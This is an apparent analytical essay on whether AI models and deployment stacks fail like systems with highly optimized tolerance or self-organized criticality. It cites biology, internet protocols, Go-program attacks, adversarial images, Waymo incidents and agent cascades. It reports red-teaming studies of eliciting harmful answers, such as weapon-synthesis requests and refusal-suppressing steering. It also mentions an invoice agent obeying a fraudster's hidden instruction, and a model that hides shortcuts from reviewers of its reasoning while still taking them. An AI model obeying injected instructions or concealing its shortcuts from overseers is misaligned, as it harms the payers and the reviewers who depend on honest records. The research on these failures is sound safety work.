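A system can come to depend on the mechanisms that protect it. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, argues that when a biological system corrects its components' errors, natural selection puts less pressure on the components to perform well, so they may become less reliable. If the correction later failed, the harm would be greater than it would have been at first. Frank connects this process to hourglass patterns in biological development and engineering.

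The core is also hard to replace. IPv4 has room for only about 4.3 billion addresses, so engineers specified a successor, IPv6, in 1995. Thirty years later, a little under half of Google's users reached it over IPv6, by the company's count. Akhshabi and Dovrolis explain that the early proposals for IPv6 included new services, such as support for mobile devices, but the final version mostly added addresses. It therefore had to compete with IPv4, which was already in use everywhere, for the same applications. They suggest that IPv6 would have done better as a second protocol for services that IPv4 could not offer.

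### Cores that nobody planned

Akhshabi and Dovrolis built a model called EvoArch to show how an hourglass could arise from competition alone. The model has ten layers of protocols, and new protocols keep appearing at random layers.

1. Each new protocol chooses which protocols in the layer below to run on. It chooses each one with a probability of 90% if they are in the bottom layer, 80% if they are in the next, and so on upwards.
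2. A protocol's value is the total value of the protocols that run on it. Those in the top layer have a value of 1.
3. A protocol faces competition from any other in its layer that supports at least 60% of the same protocols.
4. If its value is a fraction $r$ of its strongest competitor's, it dies with probability $e^{-r/(1-r)}$. This is 37% at $r = 0.5$ but only about 1 in 8,000 at $r = 0.9$. Protocols that ran on nothing else die with it.

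After 100 rounds, at least 90% of the simulated networks scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect hourglass. The waist was usually near the sixth layer. When Akhshabi and Dovrolis varied all the parameters at random within wide ranges, 90% of the networks still scored above 0.75.

Most protocol deaths occur in the middle layers. Near the top, protocols support few others, so they rarely compete. Near the bottom, almost every protocol supports everything in the layer above, so competitors have similar values and survive together. In the middle, each protocol has about an even chance of supporting any given protocol in the layer above, so some end up supporting many more than their neighbours and drive those neighbours out.

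The protocol that lasts longest at the waist of the hourglass is not always the best one. When Akhshabi and Dovrolis gave the protocols in their EvoArch model different qualities, the longest-lived protocol at the waist came from the lower half of the quality range in about 30% of runs. In another version of the model, strong competition discouraged new protocols in a layer, and the winner became practically impossible to replace. The growth of IPv6 suggests that real cores are easier to replace than that. IPv6 probably grew because IPv4 ran short of addresses, a kind of scarcity that EvoArch leaves out.

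Boston University's *Hourglass paper at SIGCOMM ’11* (2011) describes the hourglass paper as the most discussed at the conference and reports that detractors thought its model failed to reflect reality. One reviewer objected that the hourglass shape was known in advance, so a modeller could adjust the rules until it appeared. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Bow-Tie Architectures in Biology*, add that the shape follows directly from the assumption that lower layers are more general. They consider that assumption unsuitable for biology.

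They propose a different mechanism. In their model, a matrix describes the strengths of the links between each layer of a network and the next. Multiplying the matrices together gives the network's overall response to its inputs, and selection favours networks whose response is close to a goal matrix. The result depends on the goal's rank, the number of its rows that are independent of one another. Here is a goal of rank 1, in which every row is a multiple of the first:

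$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 3 \\ 4 & 2 & 6 \\ 6 & 3 & 9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The factors on the right describe a network with one middle node. This node adds the three inputs with weights of 2, 1 and 3, and each output is a multiple of that sum. If the goal had rank 3, the network would need at least three middle nodes.

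A low rank makes a narrow waist possible, but most networks that meet the goal use all their nodes. Friedlander and colleagues found that the waist usually evolves only if mutations multiply a link's strength by a random number instead of adding a random number to it. A link that has nearly vanished stays weak under multiplicative mutations, while additive mutations would soon restore it. In networks with five layers of six nodes, multiplicative mutations narrowed the waist to the rank of the goal in about 80% of runs. With additive mutations, the middle layer stayed wider than the rank in at least 94% of runs. Goals of full rank never produced a lasting bow tie.

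In *Revisiting the evolution of bow-tie architecture in signaling networks*, Itoh, Kondo and colleagues (2024) reproduced these results but found that they depend on the initial strength of the network's links. If the links start weak, a narrow waist appears at least temporarily whatever the rank of the goal, and the rank only determines whether it lasts. If the links start strong, the network usually does not form a bow tie, even for a goal of rank 1.

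Their equations show why weak links matter. Suppose that the links into a middle node have the same total strength, $R$, as the links out of it. For a simple goal, and while the network is still far from reaching it, $R$ grows as

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = cR^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R(t) = \frac{R_0}{1 - cR_0t}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting strength and $c$ is a constant. A node that starts twice as strong as another takes half as long to run away. At that moment, the weaker node has only doubled in strength. The stronger node then does most of the work, which removes the pressure on the other to grow. If the links start out strong, the network reaches its goal before such differences can develop.

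Itoh and colleagues conclude that a bow tie may be a side effect of evolution instead of an adaptation, though they do not rule out selection for its advantages. Their conclusion applies to networks that carry signals. They left out metabolism because the conservation of matter makes it much harder to model.

### Whether a bow tie is evidence for highly optimized tolerance

Tanaka and colleagues present the metabolic bow tie as an example of HOT. It is efficient, highly structured and very sensitive to certain faults, which are three of the theory's four characteristic features. The fourth is a power law in the sizes of failures, but the approximate power law in metabolism describes how many reactions each substance takes part in.

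In the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, carriers take part in about 14 reactions on average, precursors in 5.5 and other substances in 2.5. Tanaka and colleagues show that the wide variation in the number of reactions per substance comes mainly from combining these groups. This number is a poor guide to how much damage removing a substance does. Deleting the carriers from a diagram of the network leaves the pathways connected, but deleting the precursors breaks them up.

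A bow tie does not produce a power law of losses by itself. In the network of 50 applications and 20 links, losing one application disables 2% of the 1,000 combinations, losing one link disables 5%, and losing the core disables all of them. No single-component failure causes a loss between 5% and 100%. A heavy tail would need other features, such as smaller cores within the system or failures that spread only partway.

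The fragility also has a different source. Large losses in the HOT forest come from rare sparks, whereas a failure of the core does great damage, even if such failures are common, because everything depends on the core. A planner who minimized the average loss would therefore give the core extra protection.

If doubling a component's protection halves its chance of failing, the best protection is proportional to the square root of the loss its failure causes, by the same reasoning as in the PLR model. A core failure causes 50 times as much loss as an application failure, so the core should get about seven times as much protection. It would then fail a seventh as often as an application but still cause about seven times as much loss on average. The tight regulation of ATP fits this pattern. But to show that the allocation is optimal, biologists would have to measure the resources that regulation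 uses and how much each kind of failure harms the cell.

In later work, Doyle looks for the benefits of architecture in performance, where they are easier to measure than in rare failures. *Architecture, constraints, and behavior* (Doyle and Csete, 2011) applies ideas from engineering and biology to the brain. Doyle and Csete are interested in "constraints that deconstrain", shared rules that leave the parts on either side free to vary.

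In 2021, Yorie Nakahira, Doyle and colleagues used a driving game to study layers of control. Players followed a winding trail while simulated bumps disturbed their steering, and the experimenters varied the delay and accuracy of the steering wheel. The group explained the results with a model in which a fast but inaccurate reflex layer corrects for bumps and a slow but accurate planning layer follows the trail. The two layers' errors add up, so a nervous system can do better with nerves of different speeds and accuracies than with identical nerves that suit neither task. The group calls such combinations "diversity-enabled sweet spots".

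In an abstract for the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative's *The Human Side of Cybersecurity Seminar Series*, Doyle claims more broadly that successful technological and biological systems share both these layered architectures and a fragility to infectious hijacking. The experiments with altered genetic codes are good evidence of that fragility in one biological core. The driving game supports only the claim about performance, because it measured ordinary steering errors and included nothing that could hijack a layer.

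## Trained AI models that are reliable on common inputs and fragile on rare ones

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average error on a large set of examples. If $L$ measures the error on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that

$$\text{minimize}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

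where $f_\theta$ is the model and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the examples. As in HOT, each kind of input counts in proportion to its frequency. If a model could improve on common inputs only by getting worse on rare ones, training would leave it weakest where inputs are rare.

### Training as an allocation of protection

The analogy works best for data. Suppose that the error rate on each kind of input is inversely proportional to the number of training examples of that kind, and that examples of one kind teach the model nothing about the others. In a random sample, an input a hundred times rarer than another has a hundredth of the examples, so its error rate is a hundred times higher. The best allocation in the PLR model also favors common inputs, but it would make the error rate on the rarer input only ten times higher.

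The second assumption is usually false. A firebreak in one corner of a forest doesn't protect the opposite corner, but a model uses the same parameters for every input, so training on some inputs can improve its performance on others. For instance, a model that has learned to add doesn't need to have seen every sum in training.

A model's capacity also differs from a fixed budget of barriers because developers can train a larger model, and many networks already have more parameters than they seem to need. The workshop report *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) describes a talk in which Frank compared such over-parameterized networks, which often perform very well, with the dense control networks of cells.

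The analogy also fails for the size of losses. A rare spark in the HOT forest burns more trees, whereas a rare input only makes an error more likely. One wrong answer doesn't set off others unless something connects them, such as failures that pass between components. A single model therefore has no obvious source of heavy-tailed losses for SOC to explain. Only HOT's second feature, hypersensitivity to unanticipated disturbances, still applies.

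### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family was built from a seed question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries.

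The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Much of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time.

The drop is therefore weak evidence that errors are concentrated on particular inputs. The breakdown by question type is better evidence, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. But a HOT explanation also requires these questions to be rare in the training data, and questions that are easy for people may be rare or common in that data.

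### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer can test a model on perhaps a thousand queries before releasing it to users who will send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst query will be in a much larger sample than the one they tested. They start from each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. $p$ can be above zero even if the model refused every time in the test.

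1. Estimate $p$ for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high: $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, which corresponds to the worst of $n$ queries.

Solving for the probability of that worst query gives

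$$-\ln p_{\text{worst}}(n) = C\,n^{-c}, \qquad c = -\frac{1}{a}, \quad C = e^{b/a}$$

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4, and it shrinks by another third of its remaining size with every further tenfold increase in $n$.

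| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the tail of the scores falls exponentially. The resulting power law is in the logarithm of a probability, and even normally distributed scores lead to the Gumbel pattern, so the line is not evidence of either HOT or SOC.

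To test the method, they had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to get instructions for making it. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of the top ten. The normal-curve method underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten.

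That accuracy is useful to a developer who would otherwise see only a list of refusals. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt. In HOT terms, it can forecast rare sparks only while their distribution stays the same.

Rare failures also occur when the input stays the same, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models that had been through safety training. They repeated each request 10,000 times and used no tricks to get around that training.

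| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

(The single try always took the likeliest next word, while the repeated tries sampled at random.)

Sampling this often takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also built an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity away from refusal. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's. If the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, then 500 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing none. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, 500 samples contain about 50, each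 with a weight of about 1/1,000, which gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000. In tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

An allocation argument could explain why these harmful answers remain. An answer that appears once in 10,000 tries will hardly ever come up during training, so penalizing harmful answers when they appear does little to make it rarer. But a language model that samples at random gives almost any text some small probability, however it was trained, so low but positive probabilities are weak evidence for HOT. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can change the probability by several powers of ten, which looks more like the sensitivity to small changes that HOT describes.

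### Superhuman Go programs and strange opponents

The board game Go offers a clearer case of a disturbance that training did not prepare a model for. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program won 97% of its games against KataGo, although it loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned its strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

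The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. *ResTNet* (2024) explains that human players easily recognize these rings, but that judging one requires seeing much of the board. A program that plays only against itself presumably meets few such positions, since a strong opponent has little reason to create them.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who was already starting a small share of training games from ring positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches. They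 then trained new attackers against each defended program, which examined up to 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Original attack | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training games that start from ring positions | Never wins | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Rarely wins | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Wins 2.5% (at 512 positions) | 78% |

All three of these new attackers used variants of the ring. A fourth attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker, trained from an early starting point with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but in only 4% at 4,096.

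These results match HOT's description of fragility but not its explanation. Games starting from ring positions made up 0.08% of KataGo's training games at first and later a few tenths of a percent, and the versions trained this way defended well against the original attack. Protection against a known attack therefore took only a small share of the training games, and KataGo had lacked it because its training had not included the attack. The PLR planner, by contrast, knows about the rare category and chooses to give it few resources. Go also does not force a choice between strength against ordinary opponents and strength against strange ones, because perfect play works against both.

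In the nine-round defence, training the attackers to find attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. So the scarce resource was knowledge of the rare disturbances rather than room in the network to store the right replies.

### The cost of resisting altered images

Image classifiers show a more direct conflict between ordinary and unusual inputs. An attacker can change the pixels of a photograph so slightly that people hardly notice, and an ordinary classifier will mislabel it. The standard defence, adversarial training, replaces the average error with the average of the worst errors an attacker can cause:

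$$\text{minimize}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, for example those that shift each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated how much this defence reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The comparison covers 186 adversarially trained models on three collections of images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs.

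| Images | Average accuracy, ordinary images | Average accuracy under attack | Points lost on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, weaker attack | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The last column compares each model with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar architecture. Where Bunzel could match the architecture exactly, the average loss was between 4 and 14 points. Only two models did better than their ordinary counterparts, by about 0.4 points each.

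Tuning a model for one kind of input reduces its accuracy on another, which is the closest thing to a HOT trade-off in a single model. But these altered images are rare in a different sense from rare sparks, because an attacker looks for the weakest point of the particular model, while sparks fall without regard to the barriers. In the PLR model, a planner facing such an attacker should make all the losses equal by giving every category the same protection, regardless of how common it is.

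The trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on attacked ones has eased. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison correctly labels 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.3% of attacked ones. Researchers are still looking for better compromises, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a higher average of the two accuracies on CIFAR-100 than nine related methods achieve.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 improves with more computing power and data. They predicted that it would rise slowly and level off near 90%. People also score about 90%, because some attacks alter an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Three people and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong, and Bartoldson and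 colleagues used these reviews to judge 727 of the images invalid. Reaching the human level with existing methods would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

### Whether larger models shrink both kinds of error

One objection to the HOT comparison is that better models usually improve on common and rare inputs together. The three models that Bartoldson and colleagues highlight rank in the same order on ordinary and attacked images. In Angell and colleagues' table, a model that gives fewer harmful answers than another on one try never gives more after 10,000 tries.

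*Humanity's First Exam* shows the same pattern. For each model, Kelly and colleagues took the share of question families it got right at least once and subtracted the share it got right consistently. The difference ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Nearly all the models could answer the questions, but the best ones did so far more consistently.

Trick questions also test for this fragility. Many change one detail of a familiar puzzle, so a model tuned too closely to the familiar version should get them wrong. SimpleBench has more than 200 trick and everyday reasoning questions. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7% on it, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The benchmark's makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model they tested. Nine people are a small sample, but the human lead on these questions seems to be gone or nearly gone.

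The main evidence on the other side comes from Go. KataGo was already far stronger than any human when a weak opponent beat it, so high average strength does not rule out rare failures. Broader training helped only against the attacks it included and, less reliably, against closely similar ones.

Improvement on both common and rare inputs is still consistent with HOT. In the PLR model, a larger budget lowers every loss by the same factor, so rare failures should become less common as models grow. HOT makes a distinctive prediction only for a fixed budget, where performance on rare inputs should fall as the model is tuned more to common ones.

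### What would count as a HOT signature

One could look for this by training several copies of a model of the same size on mixtures chosen in advance, each with the same rare examples but a different number of common ones, and measuring errors on common and rare inputs separately. The rare examples stay the same because a model trained on fewer of them would usually do worse on rare inputs anyway. If errors on rare inputs rise as common examples are added, the two kinds of input must be competing for the model's capacity. If those errors fall, what the model learns from common inputs carries over to rare ones, and the analogy with separate barriers fails.

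The experiment should also include larger models. If the competition disappears as the model grows, capacity is not scarce in large models, just as firebreaks take up very little of the land in a very large lattice forest.

Researchers could train copies of KataGo with the same total computing power but different shares of games from ring positions, then measure each copy's strength against ordinary opponents and the computing power needed to train an attacker that beats it. HOT predicts that copies trained on fewer ring positions would be stronger in ordinary games, but that attackers that beat them would take less computing power to train. If ordinary strength stayed the same until the share of ring positions became large, KataGo's weakness would come from too little experience with them, and its developer could fix each newly discovered attack without noticeably weakening ordinary play.

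## Whether AI deployment stacks would show either loss profile

Companies usually deploy a model with filters that block some inputs and outputs, tools through which the model acts, orchestration software that passes tasks between models, monitoring, and people who review some of the results. In such an AI deployment stack, one component's error can become another's input. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a cascading reliability failure. It describes a study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence, in which a flawed plan was the best predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

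### What each theory requires of a stack

| Theory | Condition | Whether stacks meet it |
|---|---|---|
| HOT | Protection is scarce | Yes for human review, less clearly for automatic filters |
| HOT | Someone fits protection to known failures | Usually, since tests and review rules follow past incidents |
| HOT | Losses fall as protection increases | Plausible, but rarely measured |
| SOC | Load or autonomy grows slowly | It grows, over months |
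| SOC | Failures spread much faster than load grows | Yes, if agents act on each other's outputs within minutes |
| SOC | Repairs after incidents restore the margin | Sometimes |
| SOC | Growth and repair balance where each failure causes about one more | Unknown |

An AI deployment stack could meet the conditions for both highly optimized tolerance and self-organized criticality, as a power grid might. Its protection at any moment would fit recent failures, while growth and repairs would set the total margin over the years. But developers replace models and tools every few months, so a stack may change too often to reach any balance.

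Repairs can also do harm, whereas in the OPA model of a power grid they only add margin. In November 2026, several large US banks and the National Security Agency had outages. Forlini reports in *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) that a US senator's office linked the outages to botched patches for security flaws, which companies were hurrying to fix because AI now finds them so quickly.

Several firms usually contribute to one stack. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* uses products assembled from different firms' components as an example for its model of separate owners. A tool supplier that bears little of its customers' losses has little reason to prevent them. Many stacks also share a narrow core of the same few models.

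### A stack that assigns review by frequency

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices, and staff spend 40 hours a week reviewing its work. Three types of incident get past the filters: the agent pays an invoice twice, pays the wrong supplier, or obeys an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. The error repeats until a reviewer notices it, so doubling the review hours for one type halves the cost of each incident of that type. If a type gets one hour of review a week, each incident costs $120,000.

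Last month there were 30 double payments, 8 wrong suppliers and 2 frauds, so the manager assigns them 30, 8 and 2 hours. Then the company switches to a new model that makes fewer double payments, while more fraudsters learn the trick. The monthly total is still 40 incidents, but it now consists of 20 double payments, 8 wrong suppliers and 12 frauds.

| Rule for assigning hours | Cost of one incident of each type | Monthly loss before the shift | Monthly loss after it |
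|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $9,000, $9,000, $9,000 | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| By frequency | $4,000, $15,000, $60,000 | $360,000 | $920,000 |
| By the square root of frequency | $5,300, $10,300, $20,600 | $283,000 | $436,000 |

Before the shift, assigning hours by frequency leads to the same loss as ignoring frequency, and after the shift it leads to more than twice as much. The square-root rule, which minimizes the average loss in this example, also leaves the company vulnerable to the shift, but much less so.

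If the manager reassigns the hours to match the new counts, the monthly loss returns to exactly $360,000. This rule gives the same loss for any mix of 40 incidents of three types. No incident in this stack causes another, so the stack has no critical point, though someone who saw only the monthly totals might mistake the jump and return for self-organization. A type of incident that nobody has recorded gets no hours, and it continues until someone outside the company notices.

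The rule also depends on what reviewers can see. For example, if a developer penalized a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model might learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them. Reviewers who relied on that reasoning would then record fewer incidents, even though the losses had not changed.

Lower visibility can cause larger losses if managers assign protection based on recorded incidents. Suppose the invoice agent still pays the wrong supplier eight times a month, but the records show only three of these payments. With the original mix of incidents, the recorded total falls from 40 to 35, and the manager moves hours away from preventing wrong-supplier payments. The monthly loss rises from $360,000 to $490,000 while the records show an improvement.

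### When reviewers fall behind

In the invoice example, each type of incident has its own review hours. Many stacks instead send all requests for help to one team, which can fall behind on everything at once. Suppose requests arrive at random and the team handles them one at a time, spending the same time on each. Let $\rho$ be the share of the team's capacity in use. While the team handles one request, an average of $\rho$ new ones arrive.

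If we count each request that arrives while the team is busy as caused by the request the team was handling, the requests in one unbroken stretch of work form a branching process with branching ratio $\rho$. The average stretch contains $1/(1-\rho)$ requests.

| Capacity in use | Average requests in a stretch | Chance of more than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | about 1 in 70 billion |
| 80% | 5 | about 1 in 700 |
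| 90% | 10 | about 1 in 60 |
| 100% | No finite average | about 1 in 13 |

At full use, the length of a stretch has a power-law tail with $\alpha = 1/2$, as in any critical branching process. SOC could plausibly arise in AI deployment because a company saves money by giving each reviewer more agents to supervise, then hires more reviewers after a bad backlog. If these pressures balance close to full use, long backlogs will occur without any unusual cause. With plenty of spare capacity, they will hardly ever occur unless many requests arrive together.

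### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis sent many requests for remote help at once. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at intersections, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

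Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark lights, and the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. (SFCTA also writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars.)

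Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday. This pattern fits HOT's description of a system that copes with familiar disturbances and fails in a rare one. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

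HOT's explanation fits less well, because better protection seems to have been readily available. Within six weeks, Waymo had added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to tell its cars that an area had lost power. A planner who had weighed the risk of a large blackout would probably have added such easy protections earlier.

There are also traces of SOC. The fleet had outgrown an early procedure, which the company repaired after it failed. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some stalled robotaxis blocked others, so one stop could cause more. But a single outside event set off the surge, and nobody has published how many stops led to further stops. Waymo also declined to tell the city how many remote operators it had for its fleet, one of the numbers needed to estimate $\rho$.

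### Fewer crashes and a freeway ban

Waymo's record on ordinary crashes is much better. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

If Waymo had made common crashes rarer by accepting a higher risk of severe ones, severe crashes should make up a larger share of the total. The two percentages imply instead that serious crashes as a share of all injury crashes are about 72% lower than for human drivers. For single crashes, the record counts against a HOT trade-off, but it is weak evidence about disasters that have never happened. If a certain kind of disaster struck once every 90 million miles on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 270 million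 miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may be a poor guide to the present fleet.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Similar errors in May had led to corrective changes, but the cars kept entering construction zones.

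These incidents show errors in unusual conditions, but not the large losses that both theories are meant to explain. They also suggest how losses could add up, since cars that run the same software may repeat one mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. The earlier corrections failed, which is a problem for an SOC account because it requires repairs to restore the margin.

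### Cascades among AI agents

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) measured how far activity spreads when language-model agents respond to one another. They ran groups of 8 to 512 agents on coding, planning and reasoning tasks, and traced every delegation, revision, contradiction and merger back to the claim that started it. A power law with a cutoff fitted the sizes of these cascades better than a lognormal or a pure power law. The exponents are all above 1 when converted to the cumulative form.

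| What they counted | $\alpha$ | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Subtasks delegated | 1.28 | 118 |
| Successive revisions of a claim | 1.41 | 74 |
| Agents contradicting one claim | 1.16 | 83 |
| Claims merged at once | 1.71 | 33 |
| All activity that followed one claim | 1.22 | 1,320 |

The largest cascades grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85, or about 34-fold from 8 agents to 512. Larger groups got more tasks and so had more chances to produce a large cascade, which can explain most of this growth without any change in how cascades work. With the exponent of 1.22, this effect alone would produce growth to the power 0.82.

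Venkatesh and Cui suggest that the agents operate near a critical point. But they measured that claims with more responses attract still more, and such a rich-get-richer process can produce a heavy tail without a critical point. For delegation in planning tasks, the tail was heavier when the agents formed a mesh ($\alpha = 0.94$) than when they formed a chain ($\alpha = 1.24$). HOT predicts heavier tails in more connected systems, but nobody had placed barriers in these networks to minimize a loss, so the trend is weaker evidence for HOT here than it seemed to be for brush fires and websites.

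Hard tasks need more activity, so more activity is not always harmful, but 68% of the runs with the most intense activity failed. When Venkatesh and Cui made agents merge their results once too many branches had opened, success rates rose by 2% to 12%, but the heavy tail remained. A heavy tail in activity is therefore a poor measure of damage, since a failed task counts as one failure whether it took ten steps or a thousand.

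Small early differences can also change what a whole population of agents chooses. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents built on 13 models recommend songs based on their lyrics. When agents saw a list ranked by earlier recommendations, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the songs' later popularity better than their appeal to agents who judged independently did, and this held for all 13 models. The agents' choices departed from independent judgement about four times as far as people's had in a similar experiment, though the tasks differed. More capable models herded less, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

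Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, show that one can predict such cascades from single agents' responses. They asked a small model whether it would share a political post, varying how many of its contacts had already done so, and used the answers to forecast cascades among 1,000 agents. When one of three contacts had shared a post, the model's probability of sharing it was 0.82 for a post about gun rights and at most 0.23 for each of three other posts.

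If every agent had three contacts, each new sharer would expose two others, and the branching ratio would be about 1.6 for the gun post and below 0.5 for the rest. The same agents can therefore be above or below the critical point depending on the content, so one balance of growth and repair is unlikely to hold them at that point for every kind of message.

An agent's response also depended on how many contacts it had, even when the same fraction of them had shared a post. It almost never shared the post when 2 of 10 contacts had, but did so with a probability of 0.20 to 0.94 when 20 of 100 had. Testing one agent with the wrong number of contacts would therefore lead to a wrong prediction of the cascade.

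Errors in working systems seem to travel only a short distance before causing a visible symptom. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first symptom, with a range of two to eight. That range shows no heavy tail, but it measures distance rather than damage and covers only failed runs.

### Incident records without losses

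Nobody has published a loss distribution for AI deployment stacks. The existing records measure other things.

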